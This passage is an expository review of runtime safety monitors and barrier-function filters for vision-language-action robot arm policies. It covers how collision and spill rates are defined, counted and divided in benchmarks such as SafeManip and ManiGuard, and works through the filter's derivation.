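# Runtime safety monitors for robot manipulation and the measurement of unsafe-event rates

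## Learned manipulation policies and where a safety check can be placed

Robot manipulation is the use of a robot arm to grasp, move and place objects. Factory arms have long repeated fixed motions in closed cells. Newer systems run a policy, a program that turns camera images, the robot's joint readings and usually a written instruction into motion commands. Developers train these policies mostly on recorded human demonstrations. A vision-language-action (VLA) policy is built on a pretrained vision-language model, a neural network that already relates pictures to text. These policies handle a wide range of tasks, but nobody can tell from inspecting the network what it will do in an unfamiliar setting. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino et al., 2026) attributes this difficulty to the opacity of large networks, their poor performance in settings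 unlike the training data, and their vulnerability to adversarial inputs.

A runtime monitor checks a run as it happens and gives a verdict or an alarm. A safety filter also changes or blocks the policy's command before the robot executes it. Both are meant to lower the rate of unsafe events, which are events that break a stated safety condition, such as collisions or spills, whether or not the robot finishes its task. Measuring this reduction requires care because a monitor that intervenes changes the runs used to evaluate it.

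### One control cycle

A robot arm can put a dish away and still knock over a drinking glass near its path with its forearm. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) starts from almost this case.

Agarwal's system uses π0.5, a publicly available VLA policy. The policy takes in the current camera images and the instruction and returns an action chunk, a short sequence of commands that the robot executes before the next policy call. In this system, a chunk holds ten commands, and the robot executes one every 50 milliseconds, so a chunk covers half a second. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes the general scheme, in which the policy predicts *h* commands, the robot executes the first *k*, and the policy runs again on a fresh observation. On the laptop processor that Agarwal used, each call took about 177 milliseconds,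 and the arm waited for it. If someone slides the glass closer in the middle of a chunk, the remaining commands are still based on the old scene.

*WBAG* (Zhen, Jo and colleagues, 2026), which uses the same policy, represents each small command as seven numbers: three for the hand's displacement, three for its rotation, and one for the gripper. A low-level controller computes joint motions that should produce that hand motion, and the motors carry them out. None of the seven numbers specifies the forearm's path, which depends on the joint motions the controller selects. An arm with redundant joints can move its hand along the same path with the elbow in several different positions, so commands that move the dish correctly can still cause the forearm to knock down the glass.

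### Where a check can sit

Developers can address safety during training by fine-tuning a policy on collision-free demonstrations or by penalising unsafe behaviour, and neither method adds computation at run time. Agarwal points out that the demonstrations have to represent the hazard. If none of them had a glass beside the forearm, there is little reason to expect the policy to avoid one. Training also does not eliminate unsafe behaviour. In *SafeVLA-Bench*, a benchmark that scores simulated runs for safety after the fact, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5 further on safety labels and raised its share of safe episodes on one group of tasks from 85.0% to 90.8%, leaving about 9% for a run-time check to address.

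A filter sits between the policy and the low-level controller and requires more information than the other options: the position and shape of the glass, the position of each guarded part of the arm, and how a hand command will move those parts. In Agarwal's system, a vision-language model names the hazard at the start of the episode, a detector finds it in the images, and depth readings give an ellipsoid around it. Five more ellipsoids enclose the gripper, wrist and forearm. Before each command executes, a small optimisation finds the command closest to the policy's own that satisfies a barrier condition, which limits how fast the arm may approach the hazard. This takes about 2 of the 50 milliseconds available. The filter therefore runs within each chunk, using the arm's measured state, while the policy runs only between chunks. Zhen and colleagues note that some methods instead build the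 constraint into the process that generates the chunk.

An observer runs outside the control loop and only raises an alarm. Agia's detector compares successive action chunks where they overlap in time, on the idea that a failing policy keeps changing its planned motion. It separately asks a vision-language model whether the video shows progress on the task. The detector needs a task description, and some successful runs to set its alarm threshold, but no geometric model of the glass. It reacts only after behaviour has started to look wrong, and it looks for task failure rather than unsafe events. A smooth, steady reach that sweeps the forearm through the glass is consistent from chunk to chunk and makes good progress, so it could easily pass without an alarm.

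The last layer is the robot's own protective stop. It needs only internal measurements, such as joint torque or speed, and acts when one crosses a set limit, which in a collision means after contact. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) note in *Harnessing Embodied Agents* that robot safety standards also require an emergency stop and a means of human override. This layer is too coarse to protect the glass. A drinking glass tips over under a push of a few newtons, while Fan and colleagues used a ceiling of 200 newtons in simulation as a stand-in for a standard on human–robot contact.

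### What can follow a verdict

Qin and colleagues give a checker four possible answers before execution (allow, modify, deny, escalate) and five during it (continue, pause, stop, roll back, hand over). For the arm with the dish, the choices and their costs come to roughly this:

- Log the verdict and leave the command alone, an arrangement known as shadow mode. The task loses nothing, and the glass has no protection.
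- Modify the command, so that the arm swings wider. The policy receives no information about the correction until its next call, and by then the arm may be in a position from which the policy cannot finish.
- Block the command. The arm holds still for one step. Because each command is a displacement and not a target position, the rest of the chunk then starts from the wrong place and the hand ends up short.
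- Stop. The attempt is over, and the gripper is still holding a dish above the counter.
- Retreat to a safe pose. This takes time, and it requires a backup motion that itself stays clear of the glass.
- Hand over to a person, who has to be present and ready, while the robot keeps everything steady in the meantime.

Qin and colleagues warn that a robot often cannot pause a physical task safely unless the system preserves the task's state, and that an overly strict rule can leave the robot stopped halfway through a job.

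A filter also needs a fallback for when no acceptable command exists. In these cases, Agarwal's implementation sends the policy's original command to the robot and only logs the event. Agarwal acknowledges this and presents the reduction in collisions as an empirical result, without claiming a guarantee for the deployed system.

### The Simplex arrangement

Long before VLA policies existed, control engineers faced the problem of using a capable component that they could not verify. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) described the Simplex architecture as a way to install new control software in a running plant without risking the plant. They divided the plant's states into operational states, mishap states (those with damage or injury) and hazardous states, which lie in between. They also separated safety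 specifications, which rule out mishaps, from performance specifications. In the dish example, the state is operational when the forearm is well clear of the glass, hazardous when the forearm is too close, and a mishap when the glass is on the floor.

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes the arrangement for deep-learning controllers: a high-performance controller that is not fully trusted, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches control between them. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the arrangement to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

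*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives a rule under which the monitor rejects any command that might lead to instability and accepts every other command, without judging whether it is a good one. Sha illustrates this with a sorting program. A fast, unverified routine sorts a list, and a quick test checks whether the list is in order. If the result is wrong or late, a slow but proven routine sorts the list instead. Sha also gives an example from aviation, in which the Boeing 777's sophisticated flight controller should keep the aircraft within the range that a simpler controller, derived from the 747's, can handle.

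The safe controller does not have to be able to do the task, an asymmetry that *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats as fundamental to Simplex. It does have to bring the arm to safety from wherever the arm is, and the monitor has to switch to it while that is still possible. Simplex can therefore be only as permissive as the certified region from which the trusted controller can recover (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026, *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*). Safety filters do not depend on that region, but they have to solve an optimisation problem during the run and can chatter, meaning that their corrections flip rapidly back and forth. Simplex also becomes more cautious when it looks further ahead. In *SOTER on ROS* (2020), a simulated drone stayed further from the walls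 when its decision module checked more of the upcoming waypoints.

Returning control to the advanced controller after a safety switch matters more for manipulation than it did for plant control. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) observe in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that in the traditional design, the safe controller stays in charge permanently after a switch. A robot handling a dish would then fail its task. Their design and SOTER both allow control to return.

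The backup controller is the harder problem. Holding still is safe for an empty gripper over a bare table, but much less obviously safe for an arm with a dish halfway onto a shelf. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) showed that runtime checks can replace advance proof of the backup controller, which widens the choice of backups. However, their case studies were multi-robot coordination and groups of F-16 aircraft, neither of which involves an object in a gripper.

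### Unsafe events and task failures

An episode is one attempt at a task, from reset to success, time limit or stop. A task failure is an episode that does not reach its goal. Every episode falls into one of four cells, depending on whether it succeeded and whether it was safe. The percentages below come from Zhen and colleagues, who ran 1,600 simulated episodes with the policy alone and the same 1,600 with their filter. They counted an episode as unsafe if any object the task did not require touching moved more than a centimetre.

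| | Task completed | Task not completed |
|---|---|---|
| **No unsafe event** | Dish away, glass standing: 19.00% alone, 59.38% filtered | Dish not away, glass standing: 2.25% alone, 38.00% filtered |
| **Unsafe event** | Dish away, glass down: 39.56% alone, 0.68% filtered | Dish not away, glass down: 39.19% alone, 1.94% filtered |

Task success, the total of the left column, is 58.56% for the policy alone and 60.06% with the filter, so it barely reflects the filter's effect. The filter moved nearly all the unsafe episodes into the top row, and more than a third of all episodes now end with the glass standing and the task unfinished. Agarwal found the same shift with a different filter on the same set of tasks, where safe failures rose from 1.50% to 21.94% of episodes. Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how easily the robot can try again. The simulator also gave Zhen and colleagues'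 filter the identities of the objects involved in the task, which helped it.

The top left cell is the safe-success rate, the share of episodes that complete the task with no unsafe event. Studies such as *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) report it with the success rate and the collision rate, and the whole table can be filled in from those three numbers. The success rate alone is a poor substitute for the safe-success rate, even for strong policies. Fifteen of the tabletop policies that Fan and colleagues scored completed more than 90% of their tasks, but each had an unsafe event in 18% to 28% of its episodes.

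### Errors of the monitor

A missed event is an unsafe event for which the monitor gave no verdict early enough to act on. A false alarm is a verdict against behaviour that would not have led to an unsafe event. The intervention rate is the share of control steps (or, in some studies, of episodes) in which the monitor or filter changed what the robot did. Agarwal's filter intervened in about a quarter of control steps.

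Timing complicates the first definition. Agia counts a warning as correct if it comes at any point in an episode that fails, and reports the detection time separately. That works for a robot that has stalled, but if the danger is that the robot will hit a glass, a warning after contact is too late and should count as a miss.

Repeated checks help less than they would if they were independent. If one check detects a violation with probability *s*, *k* independent checks detect it with probability 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*, a formula that Qin and colleagues use for violations that persist. With *s* = 0.6, a single check misses 40% of violations and three independent checks miss 6.4%. Successive camera frames are hardly independent, because if the forearm hides the glass from the camera in one frame, it will probably still hide it 50 milliseconds later.

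False alarms are harder to identify once the monitor can intervene. If the filter changes the arm's path and the glass is still standing at the end, the forearm may have been about to hit it, or it may have been going to pass with two centimetres to spare, in which case the correction was a false alarm that slowed the task. We can't tell which from the run alone. Agarwal comes close in simulation by running the same episodes with and without the filter, using the same random seed for the policy, but the camera images differ after the first correction and the two runs diverge. On a physical arm, nobody can replay an episode exactly. Any claim about how many unsafe events a monitor prevents therefore depends on an estimate of what would have happened in the same episodes without it.

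## How unsafe events are defined, counted and turned into rates

A passive audit scores a policy's runs for safety without intervening in them. The monitor reads each run live or from a recording, and the robot continues after a violation. *MANIGUARD* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a simulated benchmark of household tasks, uses a passive audit so that the safety verdict cannot affect whether the robot finishes its task.

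Because nothing intervenes in the runs, there is no need to estimate what would have happened without the monitor. The rate still depends on what counts as an unsafe event, when two detections belong to the same event, and what the total is divided by. These choices can change the published rate as much as a change of policy does. The judge is the simulator check, rule checker or person that applies them to the runs.

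### One set of episodes, two definitions

Agarwal scored the same simulated episodes around moving hazards in two ways. In the first, an episode was unsafe if the hazard was out of place by more than 1 mm at any control step, summing the absolute differences along the three axes. When the simulator was moving the hazard, Agarwal measured from where it should have been at that moment. The filter lowered the unsafe share from 65.62% to 27.27% of episodes. In the second, the simulator also had to have recorded contact between the robot and the hazard, and the unsafe share fell from 53.85% to 13.17%.

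The first pair of figures gives a relative reduction of (65.62 − 27.27) / 65.62, or 58%, and the second gives (53.85 − 13.17) / 53.85, or 76%. The second figure makes the filter look noticeably better.

The gap comes from episodes in which the hazard moved without the robot touching it, which could happen if the dish in the gripper or another object pushed it. Subtracting one count from the other shows that these no-contact episodes made up 11.77% of all episodes for the policy alone and 14.10% with the filter. The whole reduction therefore came from episodes with contact, while no-contact episodes became slightly more common. No-contact episodes account for 18% of unsafe episodes without the filter and 52% with it, and including them lowers the relative reduction. Agarwal interprets this to mean that the filter removes contacts before it removes light disturbances. In some of the remaining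 episodes, the filter may have turned a direct hit into an indirect nudge, but the totals aren't enough to establish this. The four systems Agarwal compared rank in the same order under either definition, but the differences between them vary in size.

Neither definition is right for every hazard. The 1 mm test counts a harmless 2 mm movement of a glass as unsafe, but it misses a gripper that rests on a hot pan without moving it.

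### Thresholds for severity

A displacement test counts a slight nudge and a violent collision equally if both move the hazard past the threshold. Agarwal replayed the recorded actions from a set of tests with stationary hazards and measured how far each hazard moved. Without the filter, the median displacement was 147.7 mm, and more than 90% of unsafe episodes exceeded 10 mm. When the filter guarded the gripper, wrist and forearm, the median among the remaining unsafe episodes was 32.5 mm. Agarwal then raised the threshold from 1 mm to 10 mm, the value Zhen and colleagues used. Guarding the wrist and forearm as well as the gripper still had an advantage over guarding the gripper alone, but it shrank from 6.12 to 5.12 percentage points. Most of the advantage came from displacements below 50 mm.

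Unsafe events can also be defined by contact force, though this measure is less portable. In *Alpha*, a study that injects faults into a simulated robot arm, Joy (2026) counted a contact as a violent collision above 3,000 newtons, because ordinary grasps in that simulator already registered 2,000 to 2,600 newtons. Fan and colleagues used a threshold of 200 newtons in their simulator. Simulated contact forces depend heavily on the contact model and the time step, so a threshold tuned in one simulator may mean very little in another.

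Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026) used no force threshold in *SAFEMANIP*, a benchmark that audits policies against written safety rules. They counted a forbidden contact only if it lasted more than 20 control steps, or just over a second. They chose 20 steps because it was the 90th percentile of the contact durations they measured, so roughly nine contacts in ten are too short to count. This excludes harmless grazes, but it also excludes a forearm that knocks over a glass in a fifth of a second, which Agarwal's test would flag immediately. Most of the other *SAFEMANIP* rules cover only the objects involved in the task, so they would miss this event too if the glass were not one of them.

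### Merging detections into incidents

Joy's monitor checks contacts and positions 240 times a second, so a single half-second contact can produce over a hundred detections. The total number of detections therefore mostly measures how long contacts last.

The task in *Alpha* is to pick up a block and put it down elsewhere. A language model and a scripted program each planned the same 75 episodes, with various faults switched on. One fault shifts the hand's target positions outwards until they lie beyond the arm's reach, and it was the only one that led to safety violations. At its highest setting, with the scripted planner, Joy's monitor logged 124 raw detections, 2 incidents and 602 unsafe simulation steps, or about two and a half seconds. All of these numbers describe the same behaviour. (Joy describes a monitor that checks every step, so 124 detections in 602 unsafe steps presumably means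 that it logged them less often than it checked.)

Under the merging rule, an incident opens at the first step on which the monitor detects a given unsafe condition and closes only after 15 consecutive steps without it, about a sixteenth of a second. A contact that breaks off for three steps and then resumes therefore counts as one incident.

Joy tried closing times from 1 to 60 steps and got the same number of incidents with each. This is weak evidence about the rule in general, because each violation lasted hundreds of steps without a break, which left nothing to split or merge. If a glass rattled against a forearm, a short closing time would count the rattling as several incidents, and a long one could merge two separate knocks. A study that reports incidents should therefore state the closing time and repeat the count with other values, ideally on intermittent contacts.

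### What to divide by

Joy reports these counts for a condition of five episodes without saying whether they are totals or figures for one episode. The five episodes ended with identical placement errors, so totals would probably be divisible by five. Neither 124 nor 2 is, so the counts probably describe one episode. An episode could last at most 1,260 steps, or 5.25 seconds. If the counts are for one episode, 100% of episodes were unsafe, at least 48% of steps were unsafe, and the rate was at least 1,370 incidents per hour. The rate per completed task is undefined because no episode with this fault succeeded.

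The hourly figure is absurd as a forecast, because nobody runs a robot for an hour with its targets out of reach. Each of the common denominators answers a different question and leaves something out:

| Denominator | Formula | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Episode | Episodes with at least one unsafe event ÷ all episodes | Repeated events, their severity, the length of the episodes, and policies that barely move |
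| Step or hour | Unsafe steps ÷ all steps, or incidents ÷ hours of running | For steps, whether the time was one long incident or many short ones; for both, how much of the running time was idle |
| Triggered event | Violations ÷ moments at which the safety rule became applicable | How often the policy gets into the risky situation |
| Completed task | Unsafe events ÷ completed tasks | Whether the events came from many poor attempts or a few; the ratio is unstable when few tasks succeed |
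| Successful episode | Successful episodes with an unsafe event ÷ successful episodes | Everything that happened in failed attempts |

Exposure is the amount of opportunity for an unsafe event, however a study measures it. The last two rows are easy to confuse, but they can give very different figures, as Zhen and colleagues' four outcome cells show. For the policy alone, 68% of successful episodes were unsafe (39.56 / 58.56). Dividing all unsafe episodes, whether or not the task succeeded, by the number of completed tasks gives 1.34 unsafe episodes per completed task (78.75 / 58.56). The second figure is the one that matters to someone who needs a certain number of dishes put away and will let the robot keep trying.

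The safe-success rate avoids some of these problems by counting only safe completions, but calculating it requires knowing both whether each episode succeeded and whether it was safe. If only the overall success rate *S* and the share of unsafe episodes *C* are known, the safe-success rate can lie anywhere between *S* − *C* (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of *S* and 1 − *C*. For Zhen and colleagues' success rate of 58.56% and unsafe share of 78.75%, the possible range is 0% to 21.25%, and the actual figure was 19.00%.

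The safe-success rate assigns zero both to an episode that stops harmlessly and to one that smashes a glass and then fails, so two policies with equal rates can do very different amounts of damage. The rate also depends on which episodes stay in the denominator. Agarwal kept the episodes in which the filter was inactive. Excluding them would have given the performance of a filter that always switches on, rather than the one that would be in use.

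### From simulator state to a rule

SafeManip is the most detailed attempt so far to count by triggered events. Its checker reads simulator records that the policy never receives: the list of contacts, the position and velocity of every object, the gripper's state, and how far each drawer or door is open. Every 50 milliseconds, it reduces these records to predicates, statements that are either true or false at that moment.

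The checker counts an object as grasped when at least two parts of the fingers touch it and the fingers have closed past a set point. Simulated contacts flicker, so a change has to last five steps before the checker accepts it. Huang and colleagues based this number on data for object stability, where noise lasted one or two steps and stable periods lasted seven or more. The grasp counts as stable while the object moves with the hand. At each step, the checker works out where the object would be if it were fixed to the hand, and calls the grasp unstable if the real position is off by 3 cm or the angle by 0.3 radians. Because the comparison restarts at every step, an object has to drift 3 cm in a single step, or 0.6 metres per second, to reach the position limit. A dish that slides slowly out of the fingers therefore never counts as an unstable grasp.

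The rules combine predicates in linear temporal logic over finite traces, or LTLf. A trace is the list of predicates that hold at each step, and it is finite because the episode ends. LTLf adds a few operators about time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". □ means "always", ◇ means "eventually", and U means "until". The rule for a stable grasp is

□(ObjGrasped → (StableGrasp U ObjReleased))

or, in words: at every step, if the robot has grasped an object, the grasp must stay stable until the robot releases it. Other rules require a released object to settle, forbid the gripper from entering a drawer that is only partly open, and forbid contact with clean things after contact with raw food. The rules refer to properties such as "raw" or "fragile" and not to particular objects, so a single rule covers many tasks.

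A small change in a formula can alter which events count as unsafe. On the project page for an earlier version of their paper, Huang and colleagues wrote a contact rule that forbade only collisions that were also bad contacts. The rule in the revised paper forbids any collision or bad contact.

### The automaton and its two ratios

Standard software translates each formula into a finite automaton, a machine with a handful of states that moves from one to another as each step's predicates arrive. The automaton for the grasp rule has three:

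1. Nothing is pending. The automaton stays here while the robot holds no object.
2. The robot holds an object, and the rule is waiting for a release. A clean release leads back to the first state.
3. The grasp became unstable before the release. This state has no exit.

The third state correctly records that the robot broke the rule, but the automaton is then useless for counting because it cannot record whether the robot recovered its grip, how long the violation lasted or whether it happened again. Huang and colleagues therefore gave every rule a second formula that describes recovery. When the automaton reaches the violated state, the checker logs a violation and starts testing for the recovery condition. Once that condition holds, the checker resets the automaton to the first state, a step they call re-arming.

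Re-arming gives three totals for each rule. *N* is the number of triggered events, or times the rule became applicable and the robot then satisfied or broke it. *V* is the number of violations, and *U* is the number of steps spent in violation. Suppose a robot grasps a dish three times in an episode. The first two grasps are clean, but on the third the dish is loose for eight steps. Then *V*/*N* is 1/3 and *U*/*N* is 8/3, or about 2.7 unsafe steps per grasp. Aggregate figures sum each total over all rules and episodes before dividing.

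*V*/*N* is not a probability, because it can exceed one. For contamination, it ranged from 1.15 to 1.96, because one contact with raw food can lead to several violations before the episode ends. The robot cannot clean itself in these simulated kitchens, and the tasks often put raw food in its way, so Huang and colleagues treat contamination violations as a property of the benchmark rather than of the policies.

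The formulas that the checker runs are also more elaborate than the published templates. Taken literally, the grasp rule is violated if the recording stops while the robot is still holding its object correctly, because the release never comes. The rule is also satisfied when a dish slips out of the fingers and lands, because that looks like a release. Huang and colleagues fixed the first problem with a weaker "until" that does not require a release. For the second, they added a rule that the end of a grasp must show some sign of intent, such as an opening gripper or an object that already has something under it. That rule would catch the dish that slid out slowly and fell. They also limited each "eventually" to five seconds, since otherwise the checker could not report a violation until the last step of the episode. These changes turned the ten templates into 20 rules.

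### What the audit found

Huang and colleagues tested seven policies, using versions released by their developers or community members. Five ran on 50 kitchen tasks from the RoboCasa365 benchmark, and all seven ran on 40 simpler tabletop tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. Each policy attempted each task 50 times, for a total of 2,500 episodes per policy on RoboCasa365 and 2,000 on LIBERO.

Depending on the policy, 29% to 42% of episodes on RoboCasa365 broke at least one rule, compared with 3% to 27% on LIBERO. This is partly because six of the 20 rules never apply on LIBERO, which has no taps or raw food. The per-episode shares from the two benchmarks are therefore not comparable.

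Failed episodes had between 1.7 and 7 times as many violations per triggered event as successful ones. They also triggered more events in total but covered fewer of the rules that normally apply during a task, as happens when a robot keeps retrying the same grasp. Successful episodes still had 0.007 to 0.041 violations per triggered event. For tasks that involve plating and serving food, successful episodes had a higher violation rate than the average of all episodes (about 0.10 against 0.06).

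The choice of denominator matters most in the results on task length. The share of unsafe episodes rose from 12% on the shortest RoboCasa365 tasks to 60% on the longest. Some rise is expected because longer tasks offer more chances to go wrong. But violations per triggered event also rose, from about 0.03 to about 0.075, so the policies handled each risky moment less well. A per-episode rate alone would not have separated these two effects. However, both rates ranked the policies in the same order on each benchmark.

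On LIBERO, the correlation between a policy's success rate and its violations per triggered event was −0.99, so more successful policies had fewer violations. On RoboCasa365, the harder benchmark, the correlation was +0.66, which was not statistically significant. Huang and colleagues describe the relationship there as inverted, but five policies are too few to establish that, since the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.5 to +0.97. The LIBERO result is stronger evidence, but it comes from seven policies, and one of them, OpenVLA, had by far the worst collision record and could account for much of the trend. The data support only the weaker claim that a high success rate does not guarantee a low violation rate.

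The number of violations per triggered event can stay nearly constant even when a household would see fewer accidents. Huang and colleagues compared three versions of the same base model with different training. Success rose from 17.8% in the least capable version to 54.7% in the most capable, while violations per triggered event stayed between 0.049 and 0.055. The total number of violations fell by 26% because the number of triggered events fell by 26%.

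The problem is worst for collisions, where the trigger is itself an unintended contact. The denominator *N* then counts contacts that the policy should not have made, so a policy that brushes briefly against everything in its path gets a large *N* and a misleadingly low *V*/*N*. This also affects the aggregate figures, because on RoboCasa365 the policies triggered the collision and contact category more than any other, between 8.3 and 18.8 times per episode. Papers that report *V*/*N* should always report *N* per episode as well.

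### Checking the judge

These figures are only as reliable as the checker that produced them. Huang and colleagues first ran it on human demonstrations, which are recordings of people steering the simulated robot through successful runs. It found violations in 0.73% of cases on RoboCasa365, compared with 6.6% for the policies, and in 0.10% on LIBERO, compared with 0.8%. A case is one rule applied in one episode, so these rates are much lower than the shares of unsafe episodes. If the checker had mostly reported false alarms, it would have flagged the demonstrations about as often as the policies.

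A human reviewer then looked at all 81 violations the checker had flagged in the demonstrations and at 19 cases in which it had found the rule satisfied, and agreed with it on all 100. This is decent evidence that the checker raises few false alarms. However, agreement might be lower on the episodes the benchmark scores, because a struggling policy moves more oddly than a human demonstrator. The reviewer could also see the checker's verdict and reasoning on screen, which makes agreement easier.

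The audit provides little evidence about missed events. If the checker were overlooking a violation in 14% of the cases it passed, a sample of 19 would still contain none of these violations about one time in twenty. The policies' violation rate was 6.6%, so the audit cannot rule out that the checker missed more violations than it found. The one-second tolerance for contacts and the slow-slip loophole could both let real events go uncounted, and 19 cases drawn from successful demonstrations would rarely include such an event. A better test would have a reviewer judge a few hundred passed cases from policy episodes, preferably failed ones, using the video and without seeing the checker's verdict.

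Huang and colleagues also varied seven of the checker's thresholds to see whether its verdicts still matched the reviewer's. Changing six of them did not affect agreement. For the seventh, the tolerance for forbidden contact, agreement stayed at 100% up to the chosen 20 steps and dropped to 75% at 40. They take this as support for 20, but the result largely follows from how they built the sample. The 81 violations are the ones the checker found at 20 steps, so a shorter tolerance will flag them all again, along with new cases that no person has reviewed.

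### ManiGuard: one verdict per constraint

ManiGuard uses the same logic and kind of automaton, but Peng and colleagues designed its tasks around the safety rules instead of adding rules to existing tasks. It has 200 base tasks in six families. In one, the robot has to close a jar before lifting it. In another, it has to remove an object from crowded tableware without toppling anything. The robot can complete any of the tasks unsafely, or fail it without doing anything unsafe.

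Each constraint has its own automaton, which does not reset after a violation, so repeated violations of the same constraint in an episode count once. The output gives a verdict for each constraint and the step at which the robot first broke it. It can show, for example, that the robot lifted the jar too early but dropped nothing. Peng and colleagues report rates per episode.

Their ordering rules use the weak form of "until": the robot must not lift the jar until it is closed, and if the robot never lifts the jar, the rule holds. The strong form would have marked a motionless robot as unsafe. The weak form creates the opposite problem, because a robot that does nothing gets a perfect safety record. Peng and colleagues deal with this by recording when the arm first touches an object that matters to the task, and they call an episode engaged from that moment. The share of unsafe episodes then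 splits into two factors:

share of unsafe episodes = share of engaged episodes × share of engaged episodes that are unsafe

π0.5 as released engaged in 41% of episodes, and 54% of those were unsafe, so about 22% of all episodes were unsafe. After training on ManiGuard's demonstrations, it engaged in 84% of episodes, and 21% of those were unsafe, or about 17.5% of all episodes. For its predecessor, π0, the share of all episodes that were unsafe rose from 16.7% to 23.8% with the same training, although the share among engaged episodes fell. Before this training, the policies appeared safe in 78% to 83% of episodes but completed almost no tasks. The arm never touched a relevant object in between half and four-fifths of those safe episodes.

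Peng and colleagues do not count a violation against the policy if it occurs before the first engagement, because they attribute it to the starting scene. In other experiments, this rule could miss unsafe events that the policy caused. For example, an arm that swept an unrelated glass off the table on its way to the jar would count as safe. They report that no violation in their experiments came before engagement, so the rule did not affect their own figures.

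The main results cover four policies trained on the demonstrations, with 3,000 simulated episodes each. Each policy broke a rule in 6% to 21% of its successful episodes. π0 and π0.5 had nearly the same success rate (32.0% and 31.8%), but their shares of unsafe episodes differed by six percentage points. Safe-success rates ranged from 7.5% to 29.8% overall, and in two of the six families they were below 2% for every policy. No policy broke a rule in the crowded-tableware family. This could be because the policies acted safely or because the predicates were lenient. Safe-success rates in that family ranged from 0% to 81.2%, so some policies rarely completed the task.

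Each base task also comes in four altered versions, each changing a single factor: the colour of the target object, the wording of the instruction, the positions of the objects, or the room in the background. The safety rule stays the same, so any drop in safety is due to the altered factor. New backgrounds and colours harmed π0.5's performance the most, while rewording the instruction left SmolVLA, a smaller policy, with almost no safe successes. Peng and colleagues track the safe-success rate here rather than the share of unsafe episodes, because a policy disrupted by the change may stop engaging with the task and so appear safer.

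They also repeated part of the benchmark on a physical arm, with three policies, two task families and 30 episodes for each of twelve combinations of policy and condition. Across the twelve, results in simulation and on the physical arm were closely correlated for success rates (0.91) and safe-success rates (0.88), but not for the share of unsafe episodes (0.09). Simulation showed which policy was better overall, but not how often it would do something unsafe. The physical scenes matched the simulated ones only approximately, and an operator scored the physical episodes by eye while automata scored the simulated ones. The mismatch could therefore come from the physics, the scenes or the scoring.

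## What mathematical guarantees cover

A mathematical guarantee covers every run that meets its assumptions, including runs nobody has tried, whereas a measured rate describes observed runs. The guarantee's assumptions usually hold only approximately on a robot that relies on cameras and a learned policy, so its value depends on how far the robot departs from them.

### Deriving the barrier filter

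A barrier function h(x) assigns each state x of the robot and its surroundings a number that is positive inside the safe region, zero at its edge and negative outside it. For an arm near a drinking glass, h can be the gap between them.

Forbidding all motion towards the glass would keep h positive, but the robot could then do very little near it. The barrier condition instead limits how fast h may fall:

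dh/dt ≥ −αh

The constant α is positive and has units of "per second". Far from the glass, h is large and the condition allows a fast approach. At the edge, h is zero and the arm may not move any closer.

To see why this keeps a safe state safe, multiply h by e^(αt). The rate of change of the product is e^(αt)(dh/dt + αh), which the condition makes non-negative. The product therefore never drops below its starting value h(0), which means that

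h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt)

The right-hand side shrinks but never reaches zero, so h stays positive if it starts positive. Control engineers call this property forward invariance.

A filter also has to know how a command changes h. If the command u is a velocity, then dh/dt = ∇h(x)·u, where the gradient ∇h gives the direction in which h rises fastest. The barrier condition becomes a linear inequality in u, and the filter solves

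minimise ‖u − u_nom‖² subject to ∇h(x)·u + αh(x) ≥ 0

where u_nom is the policy's command. A problem with a squared distance to minimise and linear constraints is a quadratic program. If the policy's command already satisfies the inequality, the filter returns it unchanged. Otherwise the filter removes just enough of the motion towards the hazard and leaves any sideways motion alone.

### A worked example in one dimension

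Suppose a hand can only move towards or away from a glass, h is the gap d between them, and α is 10 per second, the value that Agarwal used. The filter limits the hand's approach speed to 10 × d per second, which is 0.2 m/s at a distance of 2 cm. At that distance, it reduces a command of 0.3 m/s to 0.2 m/s and leaves a command of 0.1 m/s unchanged. If the policy always commands a speed above the limit, the gap halves about every 0.07 seconds but never closes.

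Now let the glass approach the hand at 50 mm/s, the speed of the moving hazards in Agarwal's simulations. Agarwal's program has no term for the hazard's velocity, so it still lets the hand close at 10 × d. If the policy uses all of that allowance, then in metres and seconds

rate of change of d = −10d − 0.05

The gap settles where the right-hand side is zero, at d = −0.005 m, which is an overlap of 5 mm. Starting from a gap of 2 cm, the two shapes touch after about 0.16 seconds. The filter makes the hand retreat at nearly the speed of the glass only as the overlap nears 5 mm, after the collision.

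The gap settles at the same −5 mm even if a cautious policy asks the hand to hold still, because the filter does not intervene until d is negative. Subtracting the hazard's speed from the limit, which caps the hand's closing speed at 10 × d − 0.05, would restore the guarantee, provided that the hazard's speed is available to the filter. Agarwal lists a velocity term as a possible extension.

### From the gripper to the forearm

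Agarwal took the barrier from AEGIS, the filter introduced in *VLSA* (2025), which guards only the gripper, and applied it to five ellipsoids on the arm, three of which overlap along the forearm. For each arm ellipsoid k, the program keeps a plane that touches it, and h_k is the smallest signed distance from this plane to the ellipsoid around the hazard. While h_k is non-negative, the plane separates the two ellipsoids, so they cannot overlap. The program computes the command and how to tilt each plane at the same time.

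To work out what a hand command does to the forearm, the filter uses Jacobians, which are matrices that convert joint speeds into the velocity of a chosen part of the arm. Let J_ee be the Jacobian for the hand and J_k the one for ellipsoid k. The pseudoinverse J_ee⁺ runs the hand's Jacobian backwards and picks the smallest joint speeds that would produce the commanded hand motion. Multiplying by J_k then gives the motion of ellipsoid k:

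G_k = J_k J_ee⁺

Leaving out the terms for tilting the planes, the program is

minimise ‖u − u_nom‖² subject to a_k G_k u + αh_k ≥ 0 for k = 1, …, 5

where a_k describes how h_k changes as ellipsoid k moves.
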